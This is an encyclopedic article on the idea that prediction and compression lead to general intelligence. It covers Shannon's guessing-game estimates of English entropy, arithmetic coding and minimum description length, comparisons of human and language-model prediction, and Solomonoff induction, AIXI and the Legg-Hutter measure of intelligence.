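# Prediction and compression as a route to general intelligence, before large language models

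## How prediction, compression and intelligence are connected

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each symbol from the symbols before it. A lossless compressor is a program that stores a file in fewer bits and can restore it exactly. Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, shows that prediction and compression are two forms of one task. A good predictor of a text can serve as a good compressor of it, and the predictor's probabilities determine the size of the compressed file. From the 1950s to 2017, several groups with little contact between them went much further and proposed that a machine able to predict or compress its data well enough would be generally intelligent, or could become so. Some built contests and benchmarks on this idea, and others built theories of the brain or of ideal agents.

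Nobody disputes the mathematics underneath. The disputes concern the further steps from good prediction to intelligence.

### From probabilities to bits

The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the probability of the first symbol, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule:

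P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

A system that predicts the next symbol also gives a probability for a whole book, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive symbol. Under Shannon's coding theorem, the best possible code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol of probability p, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and about ten for 1/1000. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the length of an encoded text is the sum of the lengths of its encoded symbols.

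Suppose a model predicts the word "and" one letter at a time, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and gives the three correct letters probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 bits in total. A model with no information about English would treat all 27 symbols as equally likely, so each letter would take log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the whole word about 14.3 bits.

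Researchers usually report such results per symbol, as bits per character or perplexity. Lower is better for both. Bits per character is the code length divided by the number of characters, here 2 for the informed model and 4.75 for the ignorant one. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average code length per symbol, here 2² = 4 for the informed model and 27 for the ignorant one. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely symbols.

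Perplexity depends heavily on the unit of text. At 2 bits per character, a five-letter word and the space after it take 12 bits, so the same model on the same text has a perplexity of 4 per character and 4,096 per word. Modern systems predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each developer divides text differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in a LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token without improving their predictions. Bits per character avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

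### Arithmetic coding

Older codes wasted space because they had to give each symbol a whole number of bits, even when its ideal code length was fractional, such as 4.75 bits. Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, illustrates this with the digits of π. If a model gives every digit a probability of one in ten, the ideal code length is 3.32 bits per digit, but a Huffman code, the best whole-bit code for single digits, needs an average of 3.4. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco introduced in the 1970s, avoids this waste by coding the text as a whole.

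The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols, in alphabetical order, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice of the symbol that occurs, divides that slice according to the predictions for the second symbol, and repeats this until the text ends. The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole text. Any number inside it identifies the text, and the encoder stores one with a short binary form.

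For "and", suppose that the letters a to m together have a probability of 1/2 in second place, and the letters a to c a probability of 1/8 in third place. The interval then narrows like this:

| Letter | Probability | Cost in bits | Interval that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1/2 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| n | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| d | 1/8 | 3 | 0.265625 to 0.28125 |

The last interval is 1/64 wide, and the six binary digits 010001, which represent 17/64, identify it. The decoder runs a second copy of the model, which makes the same predictions. Since 17/64 lies between 0 and 0.5, the first letter is "a". The model then predicts what follows "a", the decoder divides the interval again, and 17/64 falls in the slice for "n". In general, the code for an entire file is a bit or two longer than the ideal length.

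Both copies of the model must produce identical probabilities. Mahoney explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that people predict text well but cannot compress it, because no two people would agree exactly on the probabilities and one person's estimates change over time.

When a model's probabilities are wrong, a code based on them is longer on average, by an amount that can be calculated exactly. If a coin is fair but a model gives heads a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4, encoding heads takes 0.415 bits and encoding tails takes 2, an average of about 1.21 bits per toss, where an accurate model would need 1. The 1-bit minimum is the entropy of the source, and the excess 0.21 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Their sum, the cross-entropy, is the loss that engineers minimise when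 they train a language model. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that ordinary language-model training already optimises for maximum compression, even if no one makes a compressed file.

Converting a compressor into a predictor is less reliable than the reverse. The usual method appends each candidate symbol to the text so far and measures how much the compressed file grows. A candidate that adds one bit gets a probability of 1/2, and one that adds three bits gets 1/8. When Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common file compressor, to continue half-finished images this way, the results were much noisier than a language model's. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) offer an explanation in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They prove that predictors and compressors are equivalent to within two bits if the compressor preserves order, meaning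 that texts in alphabetical order have compressed forms in the same order. Arithmetic coding has this property. For compressors without it, the conversion can fail badly if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies). This matters little for text because the strongest text compressors predict symbol by symbol and then apply arithmetic coding.

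### Why the model's own size counts

A decompressor can contain anything, including the file. A one-gigabyte program that prints a particular one-gigabyte file needs an archive of zero bytes, and it has learned nothing about text. Its model gives that file a probability of 1, at a cost of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and every other file a probability of 0. At the opposite extreme, a model that treats all files of the same length as equally likely takes a few lines to write down and saves nothing. A fair total has to include the model M as well as the data X:

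total length = L(M) + log₂(1/P(X | M))

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. This is a two-part code, and the rule of preferring the model with the smallest total is the minimum description length principle, which dates to Rissanen's work in 1978. It is a form of Occam's razor measured in bits, because extra complexity in a model is justified only if it shortens the encoded data by more bits than it adds to the model's description. The smallest total that any program could reach is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which no algorithm can compute.

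Large neural networks do terribly by this count. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the network's learned numbers, or weights), to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The output was 8.3% of the original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. But at two bytes per parameter the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and including it brought the total to 14,008.3% of the original size. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so the 8.3% figure may partly reflect memorised text, which the size rule is meant to account for.

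Another guard against memorisation is to test a model on text written after its training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, followed 500 Wikipedia articles month by month and found that the compression rate of Meta's LLaMA model worsened rapidly after 2020, about when its training data ended. Memorised passages can't help with the newer text, but the worse compression also reflects news that the model had no chance to learn.

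### Training while compressing

A sender can compress data with a huge network without including the network's weights in the message. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same short training program. The sender encodes the first stretch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions. The receiver decodes that stretch, and both sides train on it, which gives them the same slightly better network. The sender uses this network to encode the next stretch, and the process repeats. Statisticians call this prequential coding, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits its development to Dawid in 1984. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the receiver can rebuild the fully trained weights at the end by repeating the training on the decoded data.

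Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits this saves. In their example, Alice wants to send Bob the correct labels for 50,000 small photographs, each in one of ten categories. Bob already has the photographs. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 bits, and all of them take 166,000 bits. If Alice trains a network and sends its weights as 32-bit numbers, the weights alone take more than 428 million bits. If Alice and Bob instead both train the same network on the labels already sent, and use its predictions to encode the next ones, sending all the labels takes 45,300 bits. The resulting network labels 93.3% of new photographs correctly.

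Mahoney observes that when a compressor doesn't send its simple code table, worse early predictions use up the space saved. The two may balance for tables, but by Blier and Ollivier's figures, leaving out a neural network's weights saves far more space than the worse early predictions use, because the weights are so large compared with what they save. The main drawback is computing time, since the training has to run once to compress and again to decompress.

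The method also doesn't reward memorization, because the model predicts each answer before seeing it. Neural networks can memorize random labels and reach 100% accuracy on their training examples. But when Blier and Ollivier gave a network random labels for handwritten digits and included its weights in the code length (using a different coding method), the total settled at the length needed without a model, because the labels had no regularity to compress.

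### What a good guess requires

No program can compress every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Mahoney calculates that less than 0.4% of all possible files can shrink by even one byte. A compressor succeeds only by exploiting regularities in the data it is given, and the case for linking compression with intelligence depends on which regularities human text contains.

Learning spelling and grammar improves a model's predictions first, but only up to a point. Consider the sentence "He left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had melted." Grammar narrows the last word to a past participle. A model that gave equal probability to a thousand participles would need about ten bits to encode "melted". A model that also captured the fact that ice cream melts in the sun might give the word a probability of 1/2 and need only one bit. The saving of about nine bits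 comes from knowledge of the world that grammar can't provide.

The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, in which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter explains a prize for compressing enwik9, gives a longer example in which twelve words are missing from a passage on the web's markup languages. Simple pattern matching can fill in "HTML", because the same phrase occurs earlier. Filling in the "two" in "two types" requires some understanding of counting, and filling in "attribute values" requires expert knowledge.

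Knowledge can sometimes save much more space. A million digits of π take up about 415,000 bytes under the model that gives each digit one chance in ten. Mahoney mentions programs as small as 52 bytes that print π, so a compressor able to recognise the digits could replace nearly the whole file with such a program. But the size of a compressed file does not show which regularities made it small. About a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup, and a program that compresses only those parts better will improve its score without any more knowledge of the articles' subjects.

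### Measure, component, sufficient

Later writers drew three conclusions of different strength from this intuition and often treated them as one. Three terms from machine learning help to distinguish them. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data, without labels from people. Pretraining is self-supervised learning on a large body of data before the system is adapted to particular uses. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take from a reward signal.

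The most modest claim is that prediction skill measures intelligence. If so, ranking systems by code length on suitable text should give the same order as other tests of ability. Hutter's contest page says that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures", and the title of *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) states a version of the claim. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI developers adopt perplexity as a common yardstick for comparing models and setting shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the loss, which determines perplexity, describes only the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could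 therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

A second claim is that prediction is only one component of intelligence, and that something else is needed to turn predictions into action. Someone with a perfect forecast knows whether it will rain on Saturday, but whether they should cancel a picnic also depends on what they want. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest page also takes this position, naming compression and "utility maximization", which means choosing the actions that best serve a goal, as the key concepts in a formal definition of intelligence.

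The boldest claim is that prediction is sufficient for intelligence. A later answer on the same page states that "Lossless compression implies AI", and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes as a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. The claim can mean that perfect prediction would be enough, or that general abilities will appear as a learning system gets better at predicting what comes next. Mahoney argued for the first version, saying that perfect text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in written conversation. But on whether the benchmark built on that argument would lead to AI, the answer was "That is not known." This version could be true but of no practical use if no real machine ever came close to perfect prediction. The second version could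 hold for quite imperfect machines, but no theorem about code lengths establishes it. Delétang and colleagues caution that even a good compression rate is no strong guarantee of good generated text, because a model that continues from its own output can compound small errors.

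## Shannon's guessing game and the human level of text prediction

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimates the entropy of English, which is the number of bits per letter that the best possible code for English text would need. Nobody can calculate this number directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences. Shannon instead had people guess missing letters, which draws on the statistics that anyone who speaks a language has absorbed, usually without being able to state them. Shannon made no claim about machine intelligence, but engineers later treated the experiments' figure for how well a person predicts text as a level for machines to reach.

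### Counting letters

The simplest approach is to count. The n-gram entropy F_N is the average uncertainty about the next letter for someone who knows the N−1 letters before it and the exact frequency of every N-letter sequence. As N grows, F_N falls towards the entropy of the language. From published frequency tables Shannon calculated these values in bits per letter, first for the 26 letters alone and then with the space as a 27th symbol:

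| Statistics used | 26 letters | 27 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (all symbols equally likely) | 4.70 | 4.76 |
| Single letters | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Pairs of letters | 3.56 | 3.32 |
| Triples of letters | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Words | 2.62 | 2.14 |

Shannon had no tables for sequences longer than three letters, so the last row comes from word frequencies. The nth most common English word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n, which gives 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits for each of the 4.5 letters in an average word. Counting can't go much further, because there are more than 200 trillion possible sequences of ten symbols, too many to get a reliable count of each. Even reliable counts would miss most of what a sentence is about.

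### The guessing game

In the first experiment, a reader guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each wrong guess, Shannon supplied the correct letter and the reader moved on to the next. The reader guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly (69%) and made most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon wrote the result as a "reduced text", with a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each wrong one. "The room was not very light" became `----ROO------NOT-V-----I---`.

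The reduced text holds exactly as much information as the original, though it seems to hold much less. To show this, Shannon imagined that the reader has an identical twin, who always makes the same guess in the same situation. The twin receives only the reduced text and guesses the first letter. The text shows a dash if the guess is right and the correct letter if it is wrong. Either way, the twin now knows the first letter and can make the same second guess as the reader. By continuing like this, the twin recovers the whole passage. The decoder in arithmetic coding works the same way, with a second copy of the model in place of the twin.

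In a second version, the reader kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. On a passage that begins "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the reader needed one guess for 79 of the 102 symbols, two for 8, three for 3, and more than five for 8. The "r" of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the "v" took 17, but the next three letters took one each. A twin who makes the same guesses as the reader could recover the text from these numbers. On seeing "15", for example, the twin would make fifteen guesses and keep the last.

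The third experiment measured how much context helps. Shannon took one hundred 15-letter samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and the reader guessed each one letter by letter from the beginning, using frequency tables and a dictionary. This gave a hundred results for each context length from 0 to 14 letters, and a similar test gave a hundred more with 100 letters known. The share of correct first guesses rose from 18% with no context (the score for always guessing a space) to 60% with 14 letters and 80% with 100. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that the only reader was Shannon's wife, whom his paper thanks as Mary E. Shannon.

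### Why the answer is a range

Let qᵢ be the share of letters that the reader gets on the i-th guess. The guess numbers hold the same information as the text, so a code for the numbers is also a code for the text. A simple code based only on how often each number occurs needs −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ bits per letter. The entropy can't be higher than this, however badly the reader guesses. Shannon also proved a lower bound, which assumes an ideal reader who always guesses letters in order of their true probability:

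Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Guess counts give only a range for the entropy, because a guess shows which letter the reader thinks is most likely but not how confident the reader is. Suppose a reader is right on the first guess three-quarters of the time and on the second guess otherwise. If every letter was a choice between two candidates with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter. If half the letters were certain and the other half were even choices between two candidates, the entropy is 0.5 bits per letter. Both cases produce the same guess counts, and the two values are exactly the upper and lower bounds for those counts.

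With 100 letters known, Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Neither is very firm, since they rest on a hundred guesses. Mahoney recalculated them from the same counts and got 0.65 and 1.24, or 0.68 and 1.43 after smoothing the rare cases. He also had a compression program play the game on *Alice in Wonderland*, because a program's true code length is known. The program's guess counts gave a range of 1.30 to 2.32 bits per character, and its true code length was 1.97, about two-thirds of the way up. Mahoney expected the figure for natural language to fall lower in its range, because whole words are predictable, and on that assumption he put the entropy of English below 1.0 or 1.1 bits per character.

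Thomas Cover and Roger King tried to get a single figure for the entropy of English in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978) by having people bet on the next symbol. If a winning bet pays 27 times the stake, a player who puts half of their money on the right letter ends up with 13.5 times as much money, and one who puts a tenth on it ends up with 2.7 times as much. The growth of a player's money over a passage therefore gives the probability that the player assigned to the whole passage, and therefore its code length.

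Twelve people bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, and their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Combining their bets gave 1.25. In a second experiment, two people bet on 220 characters from a psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. Mahoney points out that betting has its own bias, because people tend to give unlikely events too much probability, which raises the estimate. Betting is also exhausting, and when Ren and colleagues tried a similar method with paid online workers, most of them gave up.

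### From a measurement to a target

In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) at IBM used a computer model instead of a human reader to predict text. The model predicted each word from the two before it, using statistics from 583 million words. On the Brown Corpus, which contains samples from 500 documents printed in 1961, it achieved 1.75 bits per character. Any model's code length is an upper bound on the entropy, so a better model could lower the figure, and the team challenged others to beat it. They thought people probably predicted English better than their model did.

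The IBM model's 1.75 and Shannon's 1.3 are not directly comparable as measures of machine and human prediction. The model had to predict 95 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, while Shannon's reader chose from 27 symbols. The texts also differed. In *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, Teahan and Cleary (1996) found that reducing a text to 27 symbols improved compression by about 10%, and that Malone's biography was easier to compress than a Thomas Hardy novel often used as a benchmark.

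To make a fairer comparison, they scanned all six volumes of Malone's work on Jefferson and used most of the text to train a compressor that predicts each character from the few before it. With some of Jefferson's own writings added to the training text, it compressed the last chapter of the book Shannon had used to 1.46 bits per character. On the passage from Cover and King's first experiment it scored 1.73, better than the weakest of the twelve bettors. So in 1996 a program with no grasp of meaning already scored within the range of individual people, at least on a short passage by an author whose work it had been trained on extensively.

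By then, researchers were treating the human figures as a target for machines. Kontoyiannis, at Stanford University, opened a note from the 1990s by asking what makes humans "so much more efficient at estimating entropy than machines". Mahoney called 1.1 bits "a value yet to be reached by the best language models" and made text compression a test for AI. The range of human figures later served as an "AI threshold" for the Hutter Prize.

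This use changed what the range meant. Shannon's two figures are bounds on one quantity, not the worst and best performance of human readers. No one has shown that a person can predict English at 0.6 bits per character. The best individual score in Cover and King's experiments, where the bets give a definite figure, was 1.26. A human level based on these measurements should be near the top of Shannon's range.

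### Newer estimates

Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's game with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their upper bound on the entropy of English, extrapolated to unlimited context, was about 1.41 bits per character for all sessions and 1.22 for the thousand best. Selecting the best sessions makes sense because entropy depends on the best possible prediction, but it also means that 1.22 describes good guessers rather than typical ones. When they drew samples of only 100 sessions, the estimates mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47 and were too low on average, so Shannon's 1.3 could easily have been an underestimate. They noted that a neural network had already reached 1.08 on Wikipedia text reduced to 27 symbols, with several hundred characters of context.

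More recent studies use language models to measure the entropy of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four fairly small models on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They kept decreasing slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Code lengths for poetry were higher and did seem to level off. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 925 stories from the online forum Reddit and got about 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. Among the genres they compared, children's stories were the easiest to predict and poetry was the hardest.

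Some results are now below Shannon's lower bound. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on the Pile, a large public collection of text and program code (a byte is about one character in English). Shannon's bound applied to one book and 100 letters of context, and the model may have seen parts of the Pile in training, so the result doesn't refute the bound. The entropy of English varies with the kind of text and the length of context, so there is no single number for a machine to reach.

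### People and language models on the same text

People and language models can be compared fairly only on the same text. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) ran Shannon's game with 184 volunteers on recent Ukrainian news articles, published after the tested models were trained. The volunteers' guesses gave a lower bound of 0.60 bits per character and an upper bound of 1.20. All nine models scored below 1.20, and the best, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.717. But the human upper bound depends heavily on which sessions are included. It was 1.83 before the researchers discarded the worst 65% of sessions, which they did because many volunteers seemed to make little effort.

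*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct comparison of people and language models for English. Sixty people, most of them paid by the hour, read web text and guessed the next token, which is usually a whole word and so much harder to guess than a letter. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words, so unfamiliar word fragments may explain part of it.

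Accuracy does not measure confidence, so a second game estimated the players' perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so players saw the true next token beside one generated by a small model and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Each answer gives the ratio between the player's probabilities for the two tokens. Since the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, enough of these ratios give an estimate of the probability of the true token. People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. This result is weaker evidence than the first game's, because some players found the scoring confusing and people are poor at expressing their confidence in percentages.

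Yet people wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing and predicting are very different tasks. Someone writing "My sister's name is" needs only one name to finish the sentence, while a predictor has to assign an accurate probability to every possible name. Much of what a model learns to lower its code length, such as the frequency of rare surnames, has little to do with writing well.

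*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes language models' advantage over people to better memory for both their training texts and the earlier words of the passage. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' wider knowledge may distort the comparison, and that a system can beat people at this task and still plan badly. Teahan and Cleary had already written in 1996 that machines can keep more accurate statistics, while people can draw on meaning and context. Bits per character combines the gains from all these sources into one number, so a machine can score better than people while understanding much less of what it reads.

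GPT-2 small predicted text better than people but was worse than them at almost everything else people do with text, which is a serious problem for using the human range as a threshold for intelligence. The result does less damage to the claim that prediction skill measures intelligence among machines. Language models built and trained in similar ways share many of the same advantages over people, so a lower code length could still indicate which is more capable.

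## Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Shannon used human readers as the standard for prediction. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI began as a field, looked instead for the best prediction any method could achieve. In 1964 he published a method that applies to any kind of data, though no computer can carry it out in full. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to Solomonoff's method and called the result AIXI, an ideal agent meant to define general intelligence mathematically. AIXI is the most precise theory linking prediction to intelligence, so its formula is a good place to check how much an agent's intelligence depends on prediction.

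### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s.

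The value of K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Mahoney explains that a program written in one language also works in another if a compiler is added to it, and the compiler's length does not depend on the string.

Mahoney also gives a short proof that no program can calculate K. If one could, another program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least n bits. Specifying n adds only about log₂ n bits to the search program, so for large n the whole program is much shorter than n bits. Yet it prints a string that, by definition, no program shorter than n bits can print.

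Compression can therefore give only upper bounds on K. A better compressor lowers the bound, but nobody can tell whether a still shorter program exists. In Mahoney's example, someone encrypts a billion zero bytes with a standard cipher and the key "foobar". A tiny program can produce the encrypted file, but the file looks random to anyone without the key, who could compress it only by guessing the key or breaking the cipher.

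### Turning program length into probability

Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads its program from a series of coin flips. The chance of flipping one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff defined the probability of a string x as the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

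The probability that a given symbol comes next is the M of the string with that symbol added, divided by the M of the string so far. In effect, programs that contradict the data drop out and the others keep their weights. This combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Occam's preference for simple ones.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs reproduce them. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 20-bit program prints "01" four times and then prints only ones. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−20), a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 appears, the short program no longer fits the data, and the long one has all the weight. The real sum covers infinitely many programs, and long ones can outweigh short ones if enough of them make the same prediction. It takes 1,024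 different 20-bit programs to equal the weight of one 10-bit program.

The sum includes the shortest program for x, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that the two quantities are approximately equal. The code length of x under Solomonoff's probabilities is therefore close to K(x), so the ideal predictor is also the ideal compressor.

### A limit on mistakes

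The same inequality limits how often the predictor can be wrong. Suppose a K-bit program generates a binary sequence, and the predictor always guesses the more probable next bit. When a guess is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding it took at least one bit. The code for the whole sequence is never longer than K bits, so the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. If a 500-bit program prints the binary digits of π, the predictor will get at most 500 of them wrong.

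Many sources are partly random, and there the aim is to match the true probabilities, μ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, up to a constant,

Σ E[(M(0) − μ(0))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ)

Here M(0) and μ(0) are the predicted and true probabilities that the next bit is 0, given the bits so far. E is the average over the sequences the source might produce, the sum runs over all time, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most about 350. Because this total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink to zero.

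*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) concludes that, computation aside, sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way". The result assumes that some program can compute the source's probabilities, and it puts no limit on how long each prediction takes. If the source is very complex, the bound on errors may be larger than any real data set, and then it guarantees nothing useful.

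### From predicting to acting

AIXI first appeared in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. Hutter started from the idea that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but wouldn't by itself produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody had defined those problems precisely. He proposed AIXI as a definition that covers all of them.

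The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action a, and the environment returns an observation o, such as a camera image, and a reward r, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible by the last step, m. If it knew the environment's probabilities, standard decision theory would solve the problem: consider every possible course of events, weigh each by its probability, and choose the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI does this with Solomonoff's probabilities in place of the unknown true ones. The programs in the sum now take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the action at step k in one line:

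aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of an environment program q that is ℓ(q) bits long |
| Σ over q | The total weight of all programs that, given these actions, print exactly these observations and rewards on the universal computer U |
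| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the last step |
| Σ over o and r | An average over everything the environment might return at a step |
| max over a | The choice of the best action at each later step |
| arg max | The action to take now, which is the first step of the best plan |

The maximums and sums alternate because each later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it uses its opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

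### What prediction leaves out

AIXI considers every program that fits its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, so its best action can differ from the one the shortest program favors. Mahoney therefore overstated the result when he credited Hutter with a proof that working out how a rational agent should best behave is "equivalent to compressing its observations", and that the agent should assume the shortest program consistent with its experience controls the environment. Suppose two programs fit everything the agent has seen. Under the 10-bit program, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives 0. Under the 20-bit program, A gives 0 and B gives 2,000. The shorter program gets 1,024 times as much weight, so the expected reward is about 1.0 for A and 1.95 for B. AIXI presses B, although it would get no reward under the shortest program.

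The reward also comes from outside the predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a "twin sister" of AIXI that looks equally far ahead and predicts equally well, because it uses the same probabilities, but chooses the actions with the lowest expected reward.

In a 2003 paper, Hutter states that active systems "cannot be reduced to induction systems". In one of his examples, the agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 or 0 at every later step, and it cannot know beforehand which action leads to which reward. Both possible environments have very short programs, yet no agent can do well in both. A predictor can keep learning after getting its first bit wrong, but this agent loses all later reward after one wrong action, so no limit like the one on prediction errors can hold for agents in general. AIXI therefore supports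 the claim that prediction is one component of intelligence, with planning and reward as separate parts.

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that comes from compression. *Atomic Units of X* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) describes this theory of compression progress as a link between curiosity and the discovery of new regularities. If a learner needs 1,000 bits to encode its past observations, and then finds a pattern that reduces this to 900, it gets a reward of 100 bits. It gets no reward for television static, because no amount of learning shortens the code, or for a familiar pattern, because the code is already short. An agent with this reward looks for things it can learn to predict but can't predict yet. It still has to plan how to find them, and curiosity alone wouldn't make it do anything people want done.

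### A universal measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, use the same ingredients to score any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The score formalises their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a complexity of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with 20. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this is unsurprising, because AIXI maximises expected reward under the same mixture of environments that the score uses.

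Unlike a compression test, the measure requires the agent to act. Legg and Hutter write that success in the real world "requires you to be more than an insightful spectator", and they report the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general AI. Hutter had begun funding a compression prize the year before. A practical version of the measure needs a computable substitute for K, and Legg and Hutter suggest one by Leonid Levin that also counts a program's running time.

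### The choice of computer

All these formulas depend on a reference machine, the universal computer that determines how long each program is. The choice of machine matters little for prediction, because changing it adds at most a constant number of errors. In a 2003 paper, Hutter wrote that AIXI also depended only slightly on the machine, and called AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI perform very badly.

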